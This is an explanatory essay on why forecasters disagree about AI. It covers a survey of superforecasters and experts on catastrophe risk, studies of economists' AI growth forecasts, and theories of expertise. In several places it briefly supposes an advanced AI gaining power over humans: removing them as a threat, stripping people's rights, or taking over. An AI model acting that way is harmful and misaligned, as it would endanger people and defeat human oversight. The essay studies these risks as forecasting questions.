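Both camps expected that by 2100 there would be AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned camp. They differed over what would follow. The median date for AI having as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023 was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the sceptics.

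The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. The last few per cent of tasks might take very long to automate, as they had with self-driving cars, and robots might lag far behind software. Powerful AI might also not be widely used, because people decide against it or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance, compared with the concerned camp's 4%.

The camps also disagreed about what an advanced AI would want. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need to hate people, and that it might use up the resources they depend on or remove them as a threat to its plans.

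At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of disasters over a longer period. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI reducing the typical country's life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned camp's median chance of at least one such disaster | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
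| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned camp puts the chance of disaster at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) concludes from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

The two camps' forecasts did converge, but the survey had both widened the list of disasters and extended the time horizon. For extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, the concerned camp's median was about 170 times the sceptics' median. For the wider list by the same date, it was less than five times as high, so the wider list alone accounts for most of the fall in the ratio. But it also increased the gap between the medians from 20 to 27 percentage points. Only the longer horizon brought the camps close on both measures, and it covers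 centuries for which nobody has a record of forecasting well.

One long-range question shows why agreeing on a future event may not settle much. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned camp and 2% among the sceptics, and the highest sceptical forecast was below the lowest concerned one. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Vincent, in the concerned camp, took the growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella, in the same camp, noted that the question excluded output from AI beyond human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had learned to manage very capable systems.

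### Different ideas of what counts as evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreement would remain even if the camps agreed about AI. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Given how many large animals died out after humans arrived, the concerned camp thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

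The dispute over Carlsmith's premises came up again here. Three sceptics said they disagreed mainly because a long chain of things would have to go wrong. Teshi, a concerned participant, agreed that chains of specific events are unlikely, but listed the things that would have to go right for people to survive. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. This could explain why a theoretical solution to alignment would have lowered the concerned group's median forecast to 2% but left the sceptics' median unchanged.

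The forecasts clearly show that neither camp trusted the other's authorities. The rest of the explanation is more tentative because it comes from the researchers' reading of comments and calls. The researchers didn't know whether training, personality or social circles had produced the different styles of reasoning. The project can't separate these causes, because nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, many of them recommended by the same organisation.

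### Better questions from conditional trees

The cruxes may have performed poorly because the participants hadn't found the right ones. The institute tested another way of finding them in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk.

Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then named an event they considered at least 10% likely that would substantially change this forecast. The interviewer could next ask what would matter if the event happened and what would matter if it didn't, so the answers formed a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

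Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then rated 13 of these questions and ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than every popular question. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

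The most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether AI systems would take away people's basic rights on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It was 3.55% as informative as perfect foresight. A question resolving by 2050, about AI causing mass deaths and governments failing to respond properly, scored 6.34% on the same measure. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

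This is good evidence that careful interviews produce more informative questions, though the popular questions were a weak comparison. People on forecasting websites mostly choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected these as clues to human extinction. The raters were also mostly sceptical superforecasters, so the comparison shows what would change their forecasts, not what would bring the camps together. As in the adversarial collaboration, the experts cared more about alignment and the superforecasters about visible harm. The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommended shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

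### How far to trust the numbers

With only eleven people in each camp, a single unusual forecaster can change a ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing groups of eleven at random from the real participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned camp's top few questions usually stayed near the top. Much of the sceptics' ranking was noise, although the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws.

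The organisers also selected people for their disagreement, and the sceptics had already kept their low forecasts through the XPT's months of debate. The project therefore shows that informed people can discuss AI risk at length and still disagree, but not how often discussion would change the mind of someone with a less settled view.

The report quotes participants at length and reprints some of their exchanges, so readers can examine some of the reasoning behind the numbers. But for 33 of the 37 questions, participants spent only about ten minutes per question and wrote a brief note. They answered one question twice, and the results suggest that ten minutes was too little. The question was whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an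 hour the figure was 17%, which meant that the disasters now lowered the estimated risk instead of raising it. The answers given after an hour ranged from 6% to 90%.

People may also be poor at predicting how much events will change their forecasts. Most of the concerned participants said that new AI policies would hardly change theirs, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because of political attention to AI.

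A more basic objection is that a single probability can't show how much a forecaster doesn't know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die. Suppose one side has a star, two sides don't, and three are hidden. The chance of rolling a star is then between one in six and four in six. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance matters more than chance in AI risk, and recommends reporting both the lower and upper bounds. A sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned participant at 20% might have overlapping ranges. However, the project's scores depend on exact probabilities, and one sceptic who had gone back and forth over the number of zeros admitted to revising the forecast with very little logic.

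### Cruxes that events have touched since 2023

All these forecasts date from the weeks after GPT-4's release, and most of the questions remain open until about 2030. The METR question runs to the end of that year. Later events already bear on four of the others.

One of the few developments that would make the sceptics less worried is a fall in corporate investment in AI to a quarter of its 2021 level. So far, investment has risen instead. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year.

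Another question was whether an AI system would be more accurate in 2030 than the median forecast of ten superforecasters. The concerned camp gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of the ten best bots statistically tied with ten professional forecasters. This result makes a "yes" look much more likely than either camp thought, although the contest was not quite the same.

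Paul Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers whose views mattered a lot to the concerned camp. According to Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* (2026), he told an audience in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A takeover would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe as the project defined it, but he doesn't seem likely to halve his estimate soon.

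The clearest result is in mathematics. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would be responsible for solving one of a set of famous open problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems, by 2030, and the concerned camp gave 10%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Neither camp had thought such a result would be very important. By their own answers in 2023, it should leave the median sceptic at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, slightly less worried than if AI had failed.

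## Whether experts disagree about AI or about the economy

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth range from under 0.1 percentage points to about 30. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 points a year to US productivity growth over a decade, while a model from Epoch AI projects that the world economy will be growing by 30% a year by 2035. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists these two estimates and twelve others, eleven of which are between 0.1 and 3 points.

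The figures don't all measure the same thing. Acemoglu estimated the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Epoch AI's figure is for total output, which also rises when companies build more machines. Some comparisons also mix time periods. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's estimate and economist Anton Korinek's scenario of 18% growth, but it compares Acemoglu's total for ten years with Korinek's growth in one year. If both are per year, the difference is about 250-fold.

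The highest figures also assume very capable AI. Korinek's 18% comes from a scenario in which AI can do all human work within 20 years. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch AI's model, said he didn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, partly because he thought such growth would take longer to arrive.

Researchers disagree about whether economists and AI insiders would forecast similar growth if they expected similar AI. Cunningham, himself an economist, thought they would: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes this sentence but reaches the opposite conclusion, that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. If Cunningham is right, news about AI progress should bring the forecasts together. The 2026 finding implies that two people could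 watch the same AI arrive and still expect very different growth.

### Two ways to reach the same forecasts

A person's overall growth forecast is an average of what they expect in different futures, weighted by how likely they think each future is. The table shows four invented forecasters who each consider only two futures, one with rapid AI progress and one without.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI | Growth without it | Growth with it | Overall forecast |
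|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Omar | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Lena | 40% | 2% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Karl | 40% | 2% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

Ruth's overall forecast is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2%. She and Omar disagree about AI but not about the economy, while Lena and Karl disagree about the economy but not about AI. Anyone who saw only the last column would find the same disagreement in both pairs.

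But different evidence would help each pair. Ruth and Omar need evidence about how fast AI is improving, and their disagreement will end once they know whether rapid progress has happened. Lena and Karl would learn little from a new AI model, because they need to know what companies can do with it and what holds those companies back.

### What the 2026 survey asked

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask forecasters how likely rapid AI progress is and how much economic growth they expect with and without it. Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026 in a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 who worked at AI companies and 25 who worked on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the organisers paid experts $100 an hour.

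Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, which is much like the one in LEAP's first round, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and writes prize-worthy novels, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world. An ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenarios don't specify whether anyone uses these abilities, since laws or customs might prevent it.

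This survey asked for the probability that each scenario would get the most votes from a future panel, whereas LEAP's first round asked what share of the votes each would get. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid.

Participants then forecast US economic growth overall and under each of the three scenarios. The median economist forecast average yearly growth from 2025 to 2029 of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The median overall forecast was 2.5%, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists attributed their modest forecasts to slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

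### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues wanted to know how much of the spread in these forecasts came from each kind of disagreement. They measured spread as variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Their method works like a lottery. Pick an economist at random, then pick a scenario using that economist's probabilities, then pick a growth rate from the range that the economist considers plausible in that scenario. Many draws give a wide spread of growth rates. The law of total variance states that the variance of a whole collection equals the average variance inside its groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. Karger and colleagues grouped the draws by scenario and by economist, which gives four parts:

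Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, I] | S)] + E[Var(E[Y | S] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | S] | I])

Y is growth, S is the scenario, I is the economist, E is an average and Var is a variance. The table gives the four parts in the same order, for economists' forecasts of growth from 2025 to 2029.

| Share of the variance | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 78.7% | How unsure each economist is about growth within a scenario |
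| 16.1% | How much economists disagree about growth within the same scenario |
| 4.9% | How unsure each economist is about which scenario will happen |
| 0.3% | How much economists disagree about which scenario will happen |

About 84% of the variance is individual economists' own stated uncertainty. The remaining 16% is disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about growth within the same scenario. Karger and colleagues concluded that economists disagree mostly about what AI will do to the economy and very little about AI itself. They found the same pattern for employment, household income and the distribution of wealth.

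Other results suggest the same thing. Economists who gave rapid progress a higher probability had only slightly higher overall growth forecasts. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study. Yet the median overall growth forecast was 2.5% in both.

### Why the last share is so small

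The economists disagreed about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. They disagreed even more about slow progress. A quarter gave it a 16.8% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

This disagreement barely affects the economists' growth forecasts because they don't expect rapid AI progress to change growth much. The last term in the formula is the variance of their probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the extra growth they collectively expect from it. That extra growth is only about one percentage point. If it were 16 points, as it would be if growth rose from 2% to Korinek's 18%, the same disagreement about AI would make this term about 256 times as large.

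Karger and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented example. One forecaster gives rapid AI a 40% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2% to 8%. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects it to raise growth from 2.4% to 6%. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario for only 3%. So the method would have supported Cunningham if the participants had expected rapid AI to raise growth enough.

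The variance formula also gives more weight to disagreement about growth than to disagreement about AI, even when both separate the overall forecasts by the same amount. Ruth and Omar's overall forecasts are 0.8 points apart, and so are Lena and Karl's, but the formula assigns 0.16 to Ruth and Omar's disagreement about AI and 0.40 to Lena and Karl's disagreement about growth. This is because the formula squares Lena and Karl's disagreement about growth with rapid AI before multiplying it by the 40% chance of rapid AI, while their overall forecasts already include that multiplication before anything is squared.

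A simpler comparison uses the economists' quartiles, which were 6.7% and 20% for the probability of rapid AI, and 2.9% and 4.5% for growth if it happens. If rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, the gap in probability changes an overall growth forecast by about 0.13 points. With a 14% chance of rapid AI, the gap in growth changes the forecast by about 0.22 points. By this rough measure, economists' disagreement about the effects of rapid AI still matters more than their disagreement about its probability, but less than twice as much.

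Only 5.6 points of the 16.1% come from the rapid scenario. The other 10.5 come from the slow and moderate scenarios, and some of that must be ordinary disagreement about the US economy, such as how much an ageing population will slow it.

The calculation also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. The researchers combined slow and moderate progress into a single scenario because they had asked for ranges of growth only overall and for rapid progress. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, but one thinks slow progress has a 20% chance if rapid progress doesn't happen, and the other thinks it has a 70% chance. Their growth forecasts for the combined scenario will be 0.3 percentage points apart, and the calculation will count this as disagreement about the economy. The effect is probably too small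 to reverse the result, because economists also disagreed about growth within the moderate scenario alone, where the quartiles were 2.2% and 3.0%.

### Other limits of the survey

The scenarios combine many abilities, from writing novels to repairing pipes, so two people may picture different AI when they read the same description. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement about AI could look like disagreement about the economy. They think the effect was small because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

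The timing is also a problem because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the first growth forecasts cover 2025 to 2029. An ability that arrives in 2030 comes too late to affect them. The study also collected growth forecasts for 2045 to 2049, and the shares were almost the same as for the earlier period, at 19.4% for disagreement about growth within a scenario and 0.3% for disagreement about the scenarios. But two economists who both assume rapid progress up to 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045.

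The researchers also had to discard some answers. They calculated each person's range for the combined slow and moderate scenario from the ranges for rapid progress and for growth overall, and sometimes no such range exists. Suppose someone gives rapid AI progress a 50% chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points for growth in that scenario but only 1 point for growth overall. The rapid scenario alone contributes at least 4.5 (0.5 × 3²) to the overall variance, which is more than the 1 that the person's overall range allows.

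Karger and colleagues report in their main text that 11% to 21% of economists' answers failed this test, depending on the question, but their appendix gives a range of 6% to 16%, with 7% for growth to 2029. Among AI experts, 22% of answers about growth to 2029 failed. People who think rapid AI progress is likely fail the test more easily, so discarding these answers may have removed some of the disagreement about AI.

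Finally, the survey showed participants numbers that may have influenced their answers. A chart of past growth appeared next to the question about future growth, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have kept forecasts close to the historical rate. Before giving their scenario probabilities, participants also read that an earlier panel's average answers to a similar question were 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. If these averages drew participants towards the same numbers, the survey understates how much they disagree about AI.

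### One profession or two

Cunningham wanted to explain why economists and AI insiders publish such different forecasts, and disagreement among economists can't explain that by itself. Suppose the members of both professions expect anything from 2% to 6% growth with rapid AI, with an average of 4%, and all expect 2% without it. If every economist gives rapid AI a 10% chance and every AI researcher gives it 90%, the average forecasts are 2.2% and 3.8%. The gap between the professions then comes entirely from how likely they think rapid AI is, even though people within each profession disagree only about how much it would raise growth.

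The survey included both economists and AI experts, and comparing them directly gives better evidence against Cunningham than the split among economists does. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, and the average AI expert gave it 62%. They differed more about the consequences. For growth from 2045 to 2049 after rapid progress, the median economist forecast 3.5% and the median AI expert 5.3%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the two groups and repeated the calculation for growth to 2029, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 15.5% of the variance, while disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for 0.4%.

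But few of these AI experts resemble the insiders who expect an economic explosion. Nearly half worked on policy, and although the organisers sent roughly 2,200 invitations to people at AI companies, only 27 of them remained in the final sample. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may have missed the most extreme views. They also cut off the pooled growth forecasts at 10% so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the variance, although some experts expected much faster growth.

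Published models include the extreme views that the survey missed. In Epoch AI's model, according to Cunningham's notes, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. The economists in the survey expected long-run growth of 3.5% a year after a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The comparison is imperfect, because the model counts tasks that AI performs, while the scenario describes what AI could do. But how quickly companies adopt AI is also an economic question, and Cunningham thought such questions were not the main source of disagreement.

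Economists also have reasons to expect modest growth even if AI is very capable. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that bottlenecks, or "weak links", restrain growth. For example, if a product takes an hour to design and an hour to assemble, and AI cuts the design time to zero, each product still takes an hour to assemble. Output per hour of work doubles, but it can't rise further unless assembly gets faster.

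In Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?*, an economist and an AI researcher both assumed that AI would be able to do most of the mental work now reserved for people, but they still disagreed about what would happen to economic growth. So at least part of the dispute between the professions is about economics, but the survey included too few people who expect explosive growth to show how large that part is.

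### One formula, two answers

Economists can also disagree about growth because they disagree about AI. Two estimates that use the same formula are an example. Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, started from Hulten's theorem. It implies that if AI makes some tasks cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by roughly the cost saving multiplied by those tasks' share of the economy. For example, if AI cuts costs by 10% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

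Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI (0.20), the share of those that it will be profitable to automate (0.23), the saving on labour costs in those tasks (0.27), and labour's share of their total cost (0.57). The result was a gain of about 0.71%, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which he regarded as an upper limit. The later NBER version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gives a lower figure of 0.66%.

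Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. The last column of the table gives his estimate with only one input replaced by theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's yearly gain with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 0.21 points |
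| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 0.15 points |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.10 points |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 | 0.07 points |

**Exposure** makes the biggest difference, and the two sides measured it differently. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study of individual tasks, which counted a task as exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study estimated a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assumed the share of economic output would be similar. Part of the threefold difference may come from how the studies defined "exposed". The rest is a question for people who test AI systems and people who do the jobs and know what the written descriptions leave out. Acemoglu's figure also relies on research on models of GPT-4's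 generation, which are now far behind the best.

Whether automating a task is profitable depends on prices as well as technology. Acemoglu started from a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, which found that automation would be profitable for US companies in only 23% of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. He used this figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel started from the same study but objected that this assumes AI will get no cheaper. They cited an estimate that computing costs were falling by 22% a year, which would leave them at about 8% of their starting level after ten years and make roughly half of the tasks profitable. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%. Specialists in computer hardware can judge how fast computing costs will fall. Managers who have installed AI systems know more about the other costs, such as connecting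 the software to old databases and checking its mistakes. A figure for computer vision also may not apply to language models.

Estimates of **the cost saving** come from experiments on people at work. Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain on professional writing tasks and a 14% gain among customer service staff to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel raised the customer service figure to about 25%, because the gain there had grown after the first month. They also added a study in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrowly defined. Their three figures average about 40%. Economists who run such experiments are the relevant experts, since they can judge whether gains on a short, well-defined task will carry over to a whole job.

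Acemoglu was also cautious because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, since their results are easy to check. Many remaining tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, depend on context and have no quick measure of success. Allowing for this, he reduced his original estimate to less than 0.53% over ten years. AI Frontiers contrasts this with Korinek's view that difficulty is continuous and that AI will keep progressing to harder tasks. Again, research on what AI can learn seems more relevant to this question than research on economic growth.

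Two estimates by economists differ mainly in the share of tasks they assume AI can affect, which is largely, though not entirely, a question about AI. The second-largest difference is over profitability, which involves both AI and economics because it depends partly on the price of computing and partly on how companies work.

Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula. If AI raises productivity growth as much as computers did in the United States from the late 1990s, it will add 0.8 percentage points a year. If it raises growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3. With this outside view, the argument is about which technology AI resembles rather than about the formula's inputs, and economic historians have more to offer on that question. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) used a more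 detailed model to estimate the gains separately for 65 US industries and found a total of up to 0.9 points a year.

### What no choice of inputs can produce

Acemoglu's formula can't produce a forecast of explosive growth, however good AI gets. If AI could affect every task, were always profitable to use, and eliminated labour costs entirely, the formula would give 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.57 = 57% over ten years, or less than 6 percentage points a year. This number is not a serious forecast of such a world, because Hulten's theorem is meant for small changes. But it shows that people who expect growth of 18% or 30% a year must reject the formula as well as the inputs.

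They reject it mainly because it leaves out research. The formula covers AI that makes existing goods and services more cheaply, and Aghion and Bunel point out that AI could also help produce new ideas. Cheaper production adds to growth only until every company has adopted the technology, but faster research could keep growth higher permanently. In the 2026 survey, the participants with the highest overall growth forecasts often cited scientific breakthroughs.

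Growth economists have long studied how research affects productivity, including whether good ideas get harder to find, but they don't necessarily know whether AI can choose a promising research question or interpret a surprising result. AI Frontiers proposes watching whether scientific output begins to rise with computing power instead of the number of researchers. Increases in patents per dollar of research spending and in the success rate of clinical trials would be early signs, though important discoveries can take years to affect either measure.

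## Matching a forecaster's knowledge to the disputed point

Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity multiplies four numbers, and no single profession knows about all of them. Most AI forecasts also require knowledge from more than one profession, which is why Armstrong and colleagues asked about expertise only after breaking a forecast into parts. Asking whether a forecaster is "an AI expert" doesn't help much, because the forecaster may be an expert on only some of those parts.

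Subject knowledge matters because few forecasts are logically complete, and someone has to fill the gaps with judgement. A pharmacologist has seen many promising compounds fail and knows the usual reasons. People without this experience can't easily develop the same feel for the subject, so Armstrong and colleagues thought outsiders should not confidently reject an expert's judgement. But experience with compounds is little help in predicting whether next year's language model will be better than this year's.

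The philosopher Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that experts deserve this trust even within their subject. He argues that they are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and cites evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This is a serious objection to relying on experts' predictions, whose accuracy depends partly on how much feedback the experts have had. But experts also know how things work now. A radiologist can say how much of her day she spends reading scans, and a forecast about her job needs that information.

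### The halo effect

People who admire someone for one quality tend to credit them with others, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, they may assume that an attractive person is intelligent or that someone skilled in one field is skilled in another. Armstrong and colleagues recommended judging a non-expert's forecast without knowing who made it. Readers who already know can imagine that it came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, an American terrorist. The exercise has worked when the forecast seems equally convincing whoever is imagined to have made it.

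This advice shouldn't be applied to everything an expert says. An oncologist's opinion that a tumour looks dangerous deserves more weight than the archbishop's. But the exercise can show readers where they are relying on who made the claim. Suppose a famous chip designer predicts that chips will be ten times faster in five years, and that half of all lawyers will therefore lose their jobs. The claim about chips should become less convincing under the archbishop's name. If the claim about lawyers does too, the reader had been assuming that the designer knows about law firms, which is probably not the case.

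### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Two experts on the same step may disagree, and most readers can't check which is right. The philosopher Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice could justifiably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He defined an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. He discussed five kinds of evidence a novice could use and saw problems with all of them.

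| Evidence | How a novice can use it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See which expert answers the other's objections | Smooth answers may only show practice at debating |
| Agreement from other experts | See how many are on each side | Some may simply be repeating what others think |
| Credentials and ratings | Compare degrees, posts and reputations | These depend on agreement with the people who award them |
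| Interests and biases | Give less weight to someone who gains from a claim | A whole field may share a bias that outsiders can't see |
| Track record | Check the expert's earlier answers | Novices can seldom find out what it is |

Novices can rarely check an expert's premises, but they may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman thought this was some evidence that the first expert knows more. This test works badly when experts talk past each other. On the hypothetical medicines panel, neither speaker answered the other, so a novice would have learned little about who knew more.

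Goldman used probability to show when agreement between experts matters. Let H be a hypothesis, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. The strength of their combined evidence is:

P(X and Y believe H | H) / P(X and Y believe H | not H) = [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

The first bracket measures the evidence from X's opinion, and the second measures what Y's opinion adds. Suppose a novice starts with even odds on H, and X has an 80% chance of believing H if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The first bracket is then 4, so X's belief in H raises the novice's probability to 80%. If Y is a disciple who always agrees with X, the second bracket is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. If Y is as reliable as X, studied the question independently and also believes H, the second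 bracket is 4 and the probability rises to 94%.

A second forecaster's agreement with the first adds no evidence for a claim if the second is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false. This can happen even if the second isn't a disciple of the first. A hundred signatures on an open letter about AI may therefore be much weaker evidence than they seem if most of the signatories formed their views by reading the same few writers.

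Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Only people with astronomical knowledge can say now whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. An astronomer who repeatedly predicts eclipses correctly must know something that other people don't. But nobody can usefully wait to see whether a forecast of an AI catastrophe comes true, so readers can check only the forecaster's earlier and smaller claims.

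*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that philosophers should give up on Goldman's question, because trying to answer it won't reliably lead novices to better-justified judgements. This objection is strongest when a novice has to choose between two experts' entire views of the future. A narrower question may have an answer that all the relevant experts accept, so the novice doesn't have to choose. But the novice still has to work out which experts are relevant, which can be hard.

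### Doing the work and talking about it

Some people know a field well without working in it. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), distinguishes "contributory expertise", which is enough knowledge to contribute to a field, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to discuss it competently with its contributors. After years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, Collins could argue with them about the noise in their instruments but couldn't have built the instruments himself.

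Contributory expertise doesn't require a degree. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Local farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills and had long kept sheep near a nuclear plant. Collins and Evans concluded from a study by Brian Wynne that the farmers knew more than the government's scientists in some respects, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Forecasters can make the same mistake about automation when they rely on written job descriptions without asking the people who do the jobs.

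The farmers and scientists didn't need to learn each other's work. Collins and Evans argued that in such cases, one side only needs to understand the other well enough to combine what both know. This is a useful standard for AI forecasters. Someone who predicts AI's effect on hospitals should be able to hold a serious conversation with an engineer and with a doctor, but doesn't have to be both.

Collins and Evans also described "referred expertise", which comes from having contributed to a related field. The managers of the gravitational-wave project couldn't do all the research they coordinated, but their own scientific work had taught them what such research involves. A former researcher who now runs an AI company may understand the company's models in this way, but research experience is much less helpful for predicting how teachers will use them.

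*Expertise Revisited I* (2015) went further and proposed that someone who has only talked with practitioners could, in principle, become as fluent in their language as they are. The researchers expected to find a limit when they tested how well blind people could talk as sighted people do, but they didn't find one. They still called the idea a bold conjecture that might be wrong.

Critics think the category of interactional expertise includes too many people. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) objected that Collins had put activists, critics, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. A review in *American Scientist* described interactional experts as able to "talk the talk" but not "walk the walk". A novice can't easily distinguish someone who understands AI research from someone who has only picked up its vocabulary. Collins and Evans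 shared part of this concern, and warned in 2015 that people shouldn't use the label to justify joining a technical debate without independent grounds for thinking they have the expertise.

### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, but studies did not find these effects. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks the necessary evidence or skills.

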